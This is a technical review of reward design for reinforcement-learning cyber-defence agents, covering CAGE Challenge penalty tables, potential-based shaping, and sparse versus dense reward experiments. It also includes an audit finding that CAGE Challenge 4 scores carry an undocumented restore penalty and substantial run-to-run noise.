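The documents that describe the penalty tables explain which events are bad and roughly which are worse. Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, say that the penalties in CAGE Challenge 2 reflect how important each system is to the enterprise, and that the defender is penalized for restoring a system because doing so disrupts legitimate users. Kiely and colleagues likewise connect each term to the defender's objective. For CAGE Challenge 4, TTCP ranks critical infrastructure first, then enterprise servers, then access to public services.

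The stated reasons don't determine the exact penalties. If a server matters more than a laptop, its penalty should be larger, but penalties of 0.2 for the laptop and 1 for the server meet that condition, and so do 0.1 and 50. Doubling the penalty for a user host to 0.2 would fit the reasons equally well, but it would cut the break-even point for a restore from ten steps to five. The choice matters in practice: Bates and colleagues found in a 2023 paper that learning algorithms are sensitive to both the size of the penalties and the ratios between them.

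Bates and colleagues criticize arbitrary penalty values, but they still had to choose some for their 2026 experiments. They set the penalty for placing a decoy at 0.25 and the penalty for restoring a machine at 0.5, reasoning that restoring a whole machine must be more disruptive than briefly disturbing one of its services. They described the decoy value as arbitrary. Researchers tend to reuse such values once they are published. *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025), for example, uses the four values from CAGE Challenge 2 unchanged.

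Hicks and colleagues want designers to justify and document a reward function against operational requirements. A security team can start with the exchange rates in the table, asking whether it would accept ten restores to prevent one step of disruption on the operational server, or leave an intruder on a laptop for nine steps to avoid interrupting the laptop's owner. If the team says no, the penalty is wrong for that site, however well the agent scores.

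### Policies that a wrong price invites

A missing or badly chosen penalty can make an absurd policy score well. The best documented example is constant restoring. Bates and colleagues trained agents in Yawning Titan for episodes of 100 steps. In one setting, where red moved first at every step, agents restored a machine on all 100 steps when they earned a point for each step with a clean network and lost none for restoring.

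Adding a penalty for restoring didn't fix this. Agents that lost a point per compromised machine and nothing for restoring made an average of 88 restores per episode. When a similar reward deducted half a point per restore, they still made 81. They had good reason to keep restoring, because Red attacked on 90% of steps and its attacks never failed, so losing half a point on a restore would usually prevent the loss of at least a full point.

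The agents may not have been doing anything wrong within the simulation. Restoring at every step kept red to the theoretical minimum for that setting, and the reward didn't account for the work that users lost. On an office network, the same policy would constantly take machines down. Hicks and colleagues warn that without simulated users, blue may learn to defend the network well while badly disrupting its normal traffic. The behaviour also depended on who moved first. When blue moved first, agents with the same clean-network reward placed decoys on 99 steps out of 100 and hardly restored anything.

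CAGE Challenge 2 deducts a full point for each restore, yet agents that Bates and colleagues trained on its standard reward in MiniCAGE restored machines about 86 times in 100 steps. They used the remove action, which has no penalty, only about three times. Around 57 of the restores were on enterprise hosts and 16 on user hosts, which fits the penalties, since restoring a server makes up for the lost point ten times faster than restoring a user host. The agents also restored the operational server about 12 times per episode, while red impacted it only 0.03 times, so blue interrupted the server hundreds of times as often as red did. This can still improve blue's score, because the formula deducts 10 points when red interrupts the server and 1 when blue does.

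But the formula doesn't explain most of this behaviour. At 1 point each, 86 restores add up to a penalty of 86 points, before counting any compromised hosts. The strong competition entry lost only about 14 points in total against the same attacker over the same number of steps. The two simulators seem close enough to compare, because Emerson and colleagues found that MiniCAGE reproduced the full simulator's rewards for six pairings of attackers and defenders. So the agents with 86 restores scored badly on the reward they were trained on. Bates and colleagues used the learning algorithm's default settings, and the agents may have settled on a poor policy. Agents trained on a simpler reward with no restore penalty restored less often, about 66 times.

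The same agents are a poor example of another predicted failure, tolerating compromises that carry small penalties. If red held all four of the user hosts that blue can clear, blue would lose 0.4 points per step, less than half the penalty for a single restore. As long as red went no further, blue would lose 40 points by leaving it alone for 100 steps, against 100 for restoring a host at every step. The formula therefore favors giving up the user subnet and guarding the servers. In the experiment, however, privileged red access occurred about 22 times per episode on enterprise hosts and 8 times on the operational server, where the penalties are larger, and only 4 times on user hosts.

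Bates and colleagues left the isolate action out of their Yawning Titan experiments, so it is still only a prediction that blue would isolate the whole network, but the listed penalties and rewards do seem to encourage it. With ten machines and an episode of 100 steps, isolating every machine loses 100 points over the first ten steps, and doing nothing for the other 90 earns back 45, for a return of -55. Restoring a machine at every step returns -100. Isolation scores higher if it works immediately, red takes over no more than three machines before it is complete, and none of the reward function's other conditions interferes. Its advantage grows with the length of the episode, because blue is penalized only once for isolating each machine and then earns half a point per step for doing nothing while users remain cut off. A penalty for every step of isolation would remove that incentive.

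The most likely gap in CAGE Challenge 4's penalties is that blue loses no points when red merely holds a machine. The listed penalties apply when users fail to work, when they reach a compromised service, or when red uses its impact action. An agent trained on these penalties might therefore learn to leave a dormant intruder in place, especially in an operational zone during its mission, when evicting the intruder could interrupt work and lose blue 50 points. A real security team might also delay eviction for an hour, but it probably wouldn't leave the intruder there for a month.

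### What a detailed table is good for

Despite these problems, a detailed table can express priorities that a simple goal cannot. A reward for keeping every machine clean treats a spare laptop the same as the server that runs a factory. It also can't reflect a shift in priority from Network A one week to Network B the next. CAGE Challenge 4 represents such shifts by changing its penalties between mission phases. Blue agents' observations include the current communication policy, so they can learn to change their behaviour when the mission changes.

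Detailed penalties can also speed up learning. If blue lost points in CAGE Challenge 2 only for an impact on the operational server, an untrained agent would have to work out which of many earlier actions had let red through. The 0.1 penalty for a user host comes much sooner, so it serves as an early warning as well as a measure of the host's value. These two purposes may call for different numbers, because a penalty large enough to teach an agent quickly could be far larger than the damage justifies.

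A more detailed penalty table has more values to justify. CAGE Challenge 2 has four penalties, and so three independent ratios between them. The tables for CAGE Challenge 4 contain 45 non-zero values, and a mistake in any of them would be hard to spot from an agent's average score.

Designers can train an agent on one reward and evaluate it with another. In their 2023 experiments, Bates and colleagues changed the simulator to produce two rewards at every step, an altered one for training and the original for comparison. A team could likewise train with whatever penalties work and evaluate the agent with a separate score, based on its own priorities, whose trade-offs it can justify.

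## Sparse, dense and shaped rewards compared

Training an agent on one reward and evaluating it with another works only if the training reward leads to a policy that also scores well in the evaluation. Reward shaping, which adds bonuses to speed up learning, can break this condition because the agent may pursue a badly chosen bonus instead of the goal. For example, a program that earns points for keeping a bicycle upright may ride in circles because turning towards its destination risks a fall. Similarly, a red agent with a large discovery bonus may keep scanning and never attack its target.

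### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a kind of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is usually higher for states that seem closer to the goal. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives its normal reward plus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

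Moving to a state with a higher potential generally earns points, and moving back loses them. Over an episode of $N$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, under the same discount. If the episode never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, then the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to nothing. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

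If each compromised host lowers the potential by 2 and there is no discounting, blue loses 2 points as soon as red takes a host and gets them back when it cleans the host. Blue learns early that losing a host is bad, but it gains nothing by letting intruders in and evicting them. A plain bonus of 2 points per eviction would reward blue each time it did this.

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may change the best policy. The exceptions are multiplying every reward by the same positive number and adding the same constant to every reward, though adding a constant is safe only if the agent can't affect how long an episode lasts.

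Designers still use bonuses that lack this form. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) includes a comparison agent trained on

$$r_t = \tilde r_t^{\text{CAGE}} + \lambda\, r_t^{\text{align}}(k)$$

Here $\tilde r_t^{\text{CAGE}}$ is a rescaled version of the gym's own reward, and $k$ stands for confidentiality, integrity or availability. The bonus is 1 if blue's action improves the chosen attribute and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The paper uses a bonus because serious harm to critical hosts is rare during training, so a penalty for it would seldom apply. But the bonus term deducts nothing when the attribute gets worse, so with a large enough $\lambda$ an agent could gain reward by repeatedly letting the attribute worsen and then restoring it.

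### Fixed-length episodes and hidden intruders

Cyber gyms usually stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, so the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ doesn't vanish. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 100 steps, $\gamma^N$ is about 0.37. Since the agent's actions influence the final state, this term can change which policy is best. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an agent can finish in either of two states. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. If $\gamma$ is above 10/99, the agent earns more shaped reward by finishing in the second state.

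Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends. For example, a user host in CAGE Challenge 2 might be compromised with five steps left. If we ignore discounting and the host's use to red as a route to the servers, restoring it loses 1 point and prevents a loss of 0.5, so blue should leave it alone. If shaping gives the compromised host a potential of -2 that still applies at the end, restoring the host earns 2 extra points and becomes the better choice. If the final potential is zero, blue gets the same 2 points at the end for leaving the host alone, so leaving it is best again. The correction also matters in competitive training, where a nonzero final potential can create a new equilibrium between the agents.

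The bonuses still cancel when blue sees only part of the network's state, although Bates and colleagues consider it an open question whether a suitable potential can exist in that case. A simulator tracks which hosts red holds, so a designer can compute the potential from the true state, and with a final potential of zero the bonuses shift every policy's return equally. However, partial observation makes the signal harder to learn from. If red takes a host without raising an alert, blue loses 2 points for no visible reason, and the learning algorithm may attribute the loss to whatever blue did last.

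In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, Eck, Soh and colleagues instead define the potential over belief states, which are the probabilities an agent assigns to the possible true states. They tested this on an agent that plans a few steps ahead. It inspects rocks of unknown quality, earns 10 points for sampling a good one, loses 10 for a bad one, and earns 10 for leaving the area. With a short planning horizon, the agent tended to take the certain 10 points and leave. A potential that favoured resolving its uncertainty about the rocks before leaving considerably raised its total under the original reward. A similar potential could reward blue for finding out which hosts are clean, although tracking beliefs about a whole network is itself a hard problem.

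Even with full observation, the designer has to choose the potential. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, call this an open challenge and also warn about the bias from finite episodes. The ideal potential of a state would be the return that the best policy can expect from it, but a designer who knew those values would have little need to train an agent. With that potential, the agent could recognise the best action from the next reward alone.

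### An inconclusive study in 2023

In 2023, Bates and colleagues ran an early test of reward shaping in cyber defence. They took the agent that had won CAGE Challenge 2, changed its training reward in several ways, and scored the results on the original penalties. They trained the agent from scratch 15 times with each reward, for 75,000 episodes each time. The organisers had fixed two bugs in the gym environment since the competition, and this alone lowered the agent's average score over 100 steps against the B-line attacker from -13.8 to -16.0.

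The other attacker, "Meander", starts with no information about the network and explores each subnet thoroughly before moving on. The table gives the average scores over 100 steps.

| Training reward | Against B-line | Against Meander |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original penalties | -16.0 | -17.0 |
| All penalties divided by 10 | -15.9 | -43.7 |
| All penalties multiplied by 10 | -16.1 | -17.2 |
| Only the larger penalties multiplied by 10 | -15.7 | -42.2 |
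| +0.1 on steps without a penalty | -15.5 | -17.0 |
| +1 on steps without a penalty | -15.8 | -17.2 |

None of the changes made a statistically significant difference against B-line, though both sets of enlarged penalties sped up early learning. Against Meander, two of the changes made performance much worse. Dividing every penalty by ten can't change the best policy, so the score of -43.7 must mean the agent failed to learn it. Bates and colleagues suggest that such small penalties gave the learning algorithm too weak a signal.

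Multiplying only the larger penalties changes the trade-offs. Blue still loses 0.1 points per step for a compromised user host, but if the penalty for a restore rises from 1 to 10 with the others, restoring that host takes 100 steps to make up for the penalty, which is the whole length of the episode. An agent trained this way could reasonably abandon the user subnet. The experiment doesn't show whether that caused the score of -42.2 or whether learning failed again.

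Adding +1 for each penalty-free step had surprisingly little effect on the scores, even though restoring the only compromised user host then yields a net gain after about one step instead of ten. Perhaps this agent seldom had to decide whether to restore a host, since it used decoys and could remove an intruder without penalty before the intruder gained root. Bates and colleagues also checked whether agents would game the bonus, for instance by not scanning machines that might be compromised, and saw no sign of it.

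They also tried a curiosity bonus, which rewards an agent for reaching states that its model predicts badly. Agents trained with the bonus did worse than the baseline, and their scores varied more. Earlier researchers had reported gains from curiosity against B-line, but they used versions of the gym that still had the bugs. Bates and colleagues later described the whole 2023 study as inconclusive.

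### Five rewards and one common score

Their 2026 study instead removes terms from the reward. It compares five reward functions in Yawning Titan and four in MiniCAGE, the corrected and faster version of CAGE Challenge 2.

| Reward | Yawning Titan | MiniCAGE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse positive | +1 if no machine is compromised | +1 if no host is compromised and red is in the user subnet |
| Sparse negative | -1 if every machine is compromised | -1 if red impacts the operational server |
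| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Dense negative | -1 per compromised machine | Not tested |
| Complex dense negative | -1 per compromised machine, -0.5 per restore, -0.25 per decoy, -0.1 for doing nothing | Standard penalties |

In MiniCAGE, the sparse positive condition presumably ignores the one user host that red always holds. The complex dense reward in Yawning Titan is Bates and colleagues' simplified version of the gym's own reward. It lacks the free allowance of 30% and the bonus for doing nothing, so the results don't show how the original would have performed.

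The Yawning Titan networks were lines of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 machines, with one fixed entry point for a red agent that attacked on 90% of steps and always succeeded. Blue could scan or restore, and in half of the experiments it could also place decoys. Within each step, red moved first, blue moved first, or they alternated, with the first mover chosen at random. Bates and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy, to train 25 agents for every combination, or 3,750 training runs in Yawning Titan alone. They evaluated every agent over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

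Returns from different reward functions aren't comparable, so the study compares all the agents on the ground truth score. At step $t$ it is

$$\text{Score}_{GT}(t) = \max\left(m_t^{\text{intra}},\, m_t^{\text{end}}\right)$$

where $m_t^{\text{intra}}$ is the number of compromised machines in the middle of the step, after one side has moved, and $m_t^{\text{end}}$ is the number at the end. Lower is better.

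The mid-step count makes a large difference when red moves first. In that case, agents trained on the sparse positive reward earned the maximum return, 100 points in 100 steps, because they always cleaned the network before the step ended. But red had taken a machine on 90% of the steps, and the ground truth score was 0.90. This is the lowest possible score when red moves first, since blue can't respond until the attack has succeeded.

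### Results in Yawning Titan

The table shows average ground truth scores for agents that could place decoys. The overall mean covers all network sizes and orders of play, and the other columns are for networks of 50 machines.

| Reward | Overall mean | Red first | Blue first | Random order | Best run, random order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 18.04 | 0.94 |
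| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 0.90 | 1.36 | 26.98 | 0.94 |
| Complex dense negative | 6.21 | 10.05 | 6.71 | 31.44 | 27.34 |
| Dense negative | 6.29 | 12.53 | 8.42 | 32.39 | 27.67 |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 22.84 | 24.33 | 33.10 | 27.00 |

The two rewards for a clean network performed much better than the other three. With 50 machines and red moving first, all 25 training runs with each of them found an optimal policy, and none of the runs with the others did. The paper reports an average of 8.73 compromised machines for the complex dense reward in networks of only five machines, which must be wrong. The overall mean of 6.21 would fit a value of about 1.65 there, so the error probably doesn't affect the ranking.

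The sparse negative reward fails because it defines success too loosely. Keeping a single machine clean is enough for a perfect return, and the agents did little more than that. When red moved first, they had an average return of 0.0, the best possible, while red held 9.3 machines on average. Bates and colleagues emphasise that the signal disappears as the agent improves, because total defeats become rare. Both explanations also fit the effect of network size. The average score is 1.19 with two machines, where avoiding total defeat is close to the real goal, and 26.76 with 50.

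The poor results for the dense negative reward are harder to explain. Its best policy is just as good as that of the sparse positive reward, because the only way to avoid every penalty is to end each step with a clean network. In networks of ten machines without decoys, with red moving first, 12 of the 25 runs found this policy. So the dense agents did poorly in this gym mostly because they had trouble learning the best policy, not because the penalties favoured a bad one.

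Bates and colleagues first ruled out the sign of the reward as the cause. They subtracted 1 from the sparse positive reward, so that blue received 0 for a clean network and -1 otherwise, and the agents did about as well as before. They also turned the dense penalty into a reward of +1 for each clean machine, and those agents did about as badly as the other agents trained on dense rewards.

A follow-up experiment with more constants suggests another possible cause. Adding a constant doesn't change which policy is best, but it initially had a large effect on the results. The standard PPO software puts a shared limit on updates to the part of the agent that predicts returns and the part that chooses actions. A larger constant led to larger errors in the predicted returns, so updates to the first part used up most of the limit and left little room to improve the policy. When Bates and colleagues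 separated the two updates and adjusted some other settings, most of the effect disappeared.

The dense rewards may have suffered from the same problem, since an agent in a network of 50 machines can lose up to 50 points per step, while the maximum reward for a sparse agent is 1. None of the five reward functions divides the dense penalty by the number of machines, which would test this. The software limit can't be the whole explanation, because agents trained with DQN, an algorithm that learns a value for each action, showed a similar overall pattern. Their mean scores were 1.12 and 1.48 for the two best sparse rewards, 3.80 and 5.44 for the dense ones, and 5.98 for sparse negative. But Bates and colleagues used mostly default settings, and dense rewards might work much better with a tuned algorithm.

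### Order of play

A sparse reward also has to arrive often enough for the agent to learn from it. In *Less is more*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) found that it didn't when blue moved first and had no decoys. Red then attacks after blue has acted, so blue can't respond before the step ends. The network can be clean at the end of a step only if red did nothing, which happens 10% of the time. This made the sparse positive reward rare, and the dense reward worked better in the larger networks.

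| Machines | Sparse positive | Dense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.06 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 3.91 | 1.76 |
| 20 | 6.98 | 2.88 |
| 50 | 12.68 | 8.30 |

These figures are average numbers of compromised machines, and the best possible average is 0.90. Once blue could place decoys, it could stop an attack in advance and earn the reward at every step. Agents trained with the sparse positive reward then kept networks of up to 20 machines free of compromise.

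In the 2026 study, adding the penalty for total defeat seems to have solved the problem even without decoys. The sparse positive-negative reward's score for 50 machines without decoys was almost certainly 1.43. The paper prints 14.31, which would be worse than either dense reward, but only 1.43 fits the averages reported elsewhere in the paper. The penalty is useless as the sole reward, but it may give an agent something to learn from before it can achieve a clean network.

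Sparse rewards did not always perform best. Among the DQN agents with decoys, when blue moved first, the plain dense reward had the best (lowest) average, at 0.77 compared with 1.25 and 2.12 for the two clean-network rewards.

Alternating whether red or blue moves first made defence much harder, because red can then move last in one step and first in the next, attacking twice before blue responds. In networks of 50 machines, the average score for the sparse positive reward worsened from around 1 to 26.98. Its best run still scored 0.94, so a good policy existed but most training runs didn't reach it. None of the 25 runs with either dense reward scored below 27. A team that trains many agents and keeps only the best would therefore see an even larger advantage for sparse rewards than the averages suggest.

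Real attackers don't take turns, so Bates and colleagues recommend evaluating agents with the attacker and defender moving in random order by default. In their own experiments, they always evaluated an agent with the same move order it was trained on. The experiments show that move order affects how well an agent can learn, but they don't show how an agent trained with the attacker moving first would perform against an attacker with different timing.

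### Is the sparse agent less risky?

Bates and colleagues claim that sparse rewards also produce agents with lower risk. They measure this with conditional value at risk (CVaR), a concept from finance that gives the average result in the worst cases. For a score $X$ where higher is worse, the average over the worst 5% of cases is

$$\text{CVaR} = \mathbb{E}\left[X \mid X \ge q_{0.95}\right]$$

where $q_{0.95}$ is the score that only 5% of cases reach or exceed. In Yawning Titan the claim holds up. The worst-case figures are 2.16 and 2.87 for the two clean-network rewards, and about 6.5 for the dense rewards.

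In MiniCAGE, the more realistic of the two gyms, the results are mixed. The table compares PPO agents trained on the sparse positive reward with PPO agents trained on the standard penalties. Red was the B-line attacker, and the counts of impacts and privileged access are averages per episode.

| | Sparse positive | Standard penalties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean ground truth score | 1.29 | 1.41 |
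| 95% confidence interval | 1.24 to 1.34 | 1.31 to 1.51 |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 3.11 | 2.02 |
| Impacts on the operational server | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Privileged access, operational server | 0.33 | 8.12 |
| Privileged access, enterprise hosts | 1.31 | 21.80 |
| Privileged access, user hosts | 20.64 | 4.20 |

The sparse positive agents have a slightly better mean, but the confidence intervals overlap. If the two sets of runs are independent, the difference is 0.12 with a margin of error of about 0.11, so it is barely distinguishable from zero. The sparse positive agents' worst cases are clearly worse. Without the worst 5%, their average would be about 1.19, compared with 1.38 for the other agents, so they do better most of the time but occasionally do much worse. DQN agents showed the same pattern, with means of 1.48 for the sparse positive agents and 1.57 for the others, and worst-case figures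 of 2.97 and 2.32.

The claim about reliability also holds better in Yawning Titan than in MiniCAGE. The team's conference summary describes the sparse agents as "far more reproducibly trained", and the results for 50 machines in Yawning Titan support this. In MiniCAGE, however, the study's measure of variation between training runs is higher for the sparse positive reward, at 0.46 compared with 0.31.

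Which agent is better depends on what a site needs to protect. The sparse positive agents mostly confined red to the user subnet, where about 93% of its privileged access occurred, without any penalty that distinguished a laptop from a server. The agents trained on the standard penalties let red into the servers far more often, but they almost always stopped it from disrupting the operational server. Red disrupted that server about once every 33 episodes against these agents, compared with about once every 4 against the sparse positive agents.

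Switching from the standard agents to the sparse positive ones would mean 0.25 more impacts and about 28 fewer cases of privileged access to servers per episode. If we ignore the user hosts, the switch is worthwhile unless one impact is more than about 110 times as bad as one case of privileged access to a server. A company worried about stolen data would probably switch, but a factory whose production line depends on the operational server might not. The ground truth score wouldn't show the factory's added risk, because it counts every machine equally and doesn't count impacts.

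Bates and colleagues also scored the agents on the standard CAGE 2 penalties. The sparse positive agents lost an average of 1.37 points per step, compared with 0.99 for agents trained on those penalties, but their median loss was lower, at 0.97 compared with 1.09. They attribute the worse average to impacts on the operational server, each of which carries a 10-point penalty. But the 0.25 extra impacts per episode account for only 2.5 points of a 38-point gap. Either the agents lose many points in some other way in their worst episodes, or the published counts and scores don't describe the same agents.

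The sparse positive-negative reward was the best reward in Yawning Titan. In MiniCAGE it includes an explicit penalty for an impact, yet agents trained on it allowed 2.56 impacts per episode, around nine times as many as those trained without the penalty. Bates and colleagues suggest that better-tuned training might reduce the impacts that agents trained on sparse rewards allow. They also suggest that the best way to protect the operational server at all costs may be to sacrifice the enterprise hosts and keep the red agent stuck there, though they consider this untenable for a real network.

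### Starting from a clean network

They recommend sparse, goal-aligned rewards by default, provided that agents can earn them frequently during training. A practical advantage is that a reward for a clean network needs no new penalties when the network changes, whereas the standard CAGE 2 penalties fit one layout. The evidence comes from two simulators with scripted attackers. The recommendation can't be checked with the same ground truth score on a live network, because computing that score requires knowing every machine that red holds, which a real defender doesn't know.

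The most important limit that Bates and colleagues acknowledge is that each episode begins in or near the goal state. The network starts out clean, so even an untrained agent collects a few rewards before the red agent spreads, and it can learn by trying to keep them coming. They don't claim that sparse rewards are better in general.

Security teams often discover an intrusion only after the attacker has spread. If red held 30 machines at the start of an episode, blue would have to clean all of them before earning its first point under a sparse reward, and an untrained agent might never do so. A dense penalty would reward progress from the first restore. Potential-based shaping could do the same without changing the best policy, for example by lowering the potential by 1 for each compromised machine and setting it to zero at the end of the episode. None of the five rewards in the study combines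 a sparse goal with such shaping.

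## What a CAGE Challenge 4 score measures

Comparing defenders by score assumes that the simulator computes the reward its designers describe. Rice and colleagues checked this for CAGE Challenge 4, the benchmark researchers use to compare teams of learned blue agents, by logging what the simulator did at every step. They found that the score includes a penalty that the published reward tables omit, and enough random noise to cast doubt on the order of the top two entries.

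They tested two defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. KEEP chooses actions with a graph neural network, a type of network built for data about connected objects. H-MARL Expert divides the work hierarchically among several sub-policies. Later papers use these two as baselines because they are the only CAGE 4 defenders whose makers released both code and trained weights, although they are not the two best. KEEP came fifth of 14 in the competition, and the four entries above it are not available for others to run. H-MARL Expert appeared after the competition and would have placed third.

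KEEP and H-MARL Expert both scored close to their published results. Over four runs of 100 episodes, KEEP averaged -191.34 against a published -193.68, and H-MARL Expert averaged -131.34 against -129.53. Most of the comparisons below use a single run of 100 episodes, in which KEEP scored -187.32 and H-MARL Expert -136.43. A team that does nothing scores about -6,593.

### Orders sent to a busy agent

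Like the five-step restore, other blue actions in CAGE Challenge 4 take time. A remove lasts three steps, and an analysis or a decoy two. TTCP's README, the instructions published with the code, tells agents to wait until an action is complete "before they are prompted to launch another action". In practice the simulator accepts an order for every agent on every step. If the agent is busy, this is what happens:

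1. The simulator checks that the order is valid, which it usually is.
2. It finds that the agent already has an action in progress and discards the new order. It doesn't queue the order or raise an error.
3. The earlier action carries on. The agent gets an observation marked "in progress", and the log shows "Sleep" for that step.
4. The simulator works out the step's penalties, then adds the cost of every order it received, including the one it discarded. Restore is the only blue action with a cost, and it costs one point.

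An agent that orders a restore on five consecutive steps therefore gets one restore but is penalized for five. Rice and colleagues confirmed this by sending four extra restore orders to an agent that was already restoring a machine. Each extra order lowered the score by a point without changing what the agent did.

A comment in the code describes the restore penalty as a flat deduction for the machine's downtime. But the README's tables already penalize downtime through users' failed work, so a restore that should lose 5 points under those tables loses 6. A discarded restore causes no downtime, so it is unclear what its penalty represents.

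An agent can avoid the penalty by waiting, provided it knows that it is busy. CAGE Challenge's tutorial *Taking an Action* lists "in progress" as one of four possible values for the success field of a raw observation. The numerical observation that TTCP documents for learning agents has no such field, so a designer who uses the numerical observation has to make the agent track how long its actions last. The alternative is an interface that passes on the raw observations. CAGE Challenge's *Getting Started* recommends that interface as a starting point for rule-based agents.

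KEEP and H-MARL Expert both read the "in progress" marker and wait while busy. Rice and colleagues switched these checks off to measure their effect.

| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score with the check | -187.32 | -136.43 |
| Score without it | -286.90 | -282.41 |
| Points lost | 99.58 | 145.98 |
| Extra restores charged per episode | 103.45 | 145.98 |

The H-MARL result is the clearer of the two because its agents executed the same actions on every step of all 100 episodes. The network therefore went through the same events, but the loss more than doubled. For KEEP, removing the check also changed the random choices that followed, so the episodes diverged, but the extra penalty still accounts for the whole loss to within the margin of error. Without their checks, the two defenders would be 4.49 points apart instead of 50.89.

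At least one published defender seems to have issued orders that the simulator discarded. Castro and colleagues built a blue agent from a language model and left Sleep out of its instructions so that it would stay active. Rice and colleagues point to the explanations the model gave for 499 of its actions in one episode. In 101 of them, the theme was that a decoy was still being deployed and the agent would order an analysis anyway. The simulator discards any such order sent to a busy agent. These orders lost no points because an analysis carries no penalty, but counting the agent's decisions would overstate what it did.

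### The restore charge in the published scores

A defender that waits still loses a point for every restore it runs. Subtracting those points from the totals gives the following per-episode split.

| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total loss | 187.32 | 136.43 | 50.89 |
| Restore charge | 77.46 | 37.20 | 40.3 |
| All other penalties | 109.86 | 99.23 | 10.6 |
| Charge as a share of the loss | 41.4% | 27.3% | |

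About four-fifths of H-MARL Expert's lead therefore comes from smaller penalties for restoring machines. Rice and colleagues warn that this is only an accounting breakdown. It shows where the score difference arises but doesn't explain why KEEP restores machines twice as often. KEEP might not gain 40 points by restoring as rarely as H-MARL Expert, because some of its extra restores may have prevented larger losses. Training without the restore penalty would probably also have produced different policies.

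A penalty for restoring isn't unreasonable in itself, and CAGE Challenge 2 has one of the same size in its published formula. But a reader of the CAGE 4 tables wouldn't know to look for it, and some published scores may leave it out. HC-MARL, a hierarchical defender, reportedly scores -146.2, but the table of its actions lists around 230 restores per episode. At one point each, the restores alone would subtract more than the whole reported loss. Either the score excludes the penalty or HC-MARL restored far less often in the scored runs than the table suggests. Rice and colleagues had not asked the HC-MARL team which explanation is correct.

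### Why one published mean is a single draw

TTCP's evaluation script can report both the mean and the standard deviation over its 100 episodes, but only the mean goes to the leaderboard. The script fixes the random seed for the environment, so the generated networks are repeatable, but not for the defender. KEEP's policy samples each action from a probability distribution, so the same command gives a different score each time. Rice and colleagues got -196.5 and then -181 in one pair of two-episode runs.

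They ran KEEP four times on the same 100 starting conditions to separate the two sources of variation. The standard deviation between repeats of the same episode was 59.39 points. Between episodes, after allowing for that, it was only 21.03. The share of the variance that comes from the defender's own random choices, and the standard error of a 100-episode mean, are then

$$\frac{59.39^2}{59.39^2 + 21.03^2} \approx 0.889, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{59.39^2 + 21.03^2}{100}} \approx 6.3$$

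The 88.9% includes all the effects of those choices, such as how red and the users respond. The figure is rough, with a 95% interval from 71.6% to 99.8%, because a few extreme episodes account for much of the spread.

The top two entries on the leaderboard scored -113.81 and -118.46, a difference of 4.65 points. Nobody has published how much either entry's score varies between runs. If they vary as much as KEEP's, two equally good defenders would score at least 4.65 points apart more than half the time, and each entry would need roughly 1,400 episodes for a gap of that size to exceed its 95% margin of error. Rice and colleagues saw a gap of 14.9 points between two runs of KEEP. The organisers of CAGE Challenge 2 ran 1,000 episodes per condition and published confidence intervals. For the fourth challenge, TTCP allowed each submission three hours to complete its 100 episodes, so computing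 time may be part of the reason for the smaller sample.

The 50.89-point gap between KEEP and H-MARL Expert is well outside this noise. Removing the restore penalty leaves a gap of 10.6 points, which is too small to distinguish reliably from noise with only a single run of each.

Scores also vary when the same design is retrained. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch with its released code, after fixing faults such as one that started every training episode from the same network layout. They stopped after 2,000 updates, where a comment in the code suggests that improvement levels off. Three runs that differed only in random seed scored -316.72, -218.71 and -189.97. The best matched the released weights, and the worst scored about 125 points lower. Two of the three were still changing when training stopped, so some of the spread may reflect how fast each run learned. KEEP's published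 score applies to one set of weights, and someone who retrains the same design could get a much worse score.

How busy agents are treated also affects learning. Rice and colleagues trained four pairs of agents, with KEEP's check applied to one agent in each pair. The agents without the check were ahead in all four pairs after 100 updates, but behind in all four from 200 updates onward. By 400 updates they trailed by an average of 250 points, even when evaluated with the check on. The check changes several things at once, including which decision is credited with rewards that arrive during a long action, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

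### One defender under different conditions

The same trained weights can produce very different scores.

| Conditions | KEEP's mean score |
| --- | --- |
| Easiest of the attackers tested | -98.52 |
| Standard attacker, actions picked at random from the policy | -187.32 |
| Same, without the busy check | -286.90 |
| Standard attacker, always the most probable action | -552.22 |
| Wrecker, an attacker that concentrates on damage | -1,115.65 |

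KEEP's loss nearly triples in greedy mode, where the agent always chooses the most probable action. One possible explanation is that a greedy agent facing the same observation will repeat the same useless action indefinitely, while one that samples from its action probabilities eventually tries something else. The standard deviation across episodes also rises from 61 to 344, which would fit a defender that gets stuck in some episodes but not others. Rice and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They are concerned that authors often don't disclose which mode they used.

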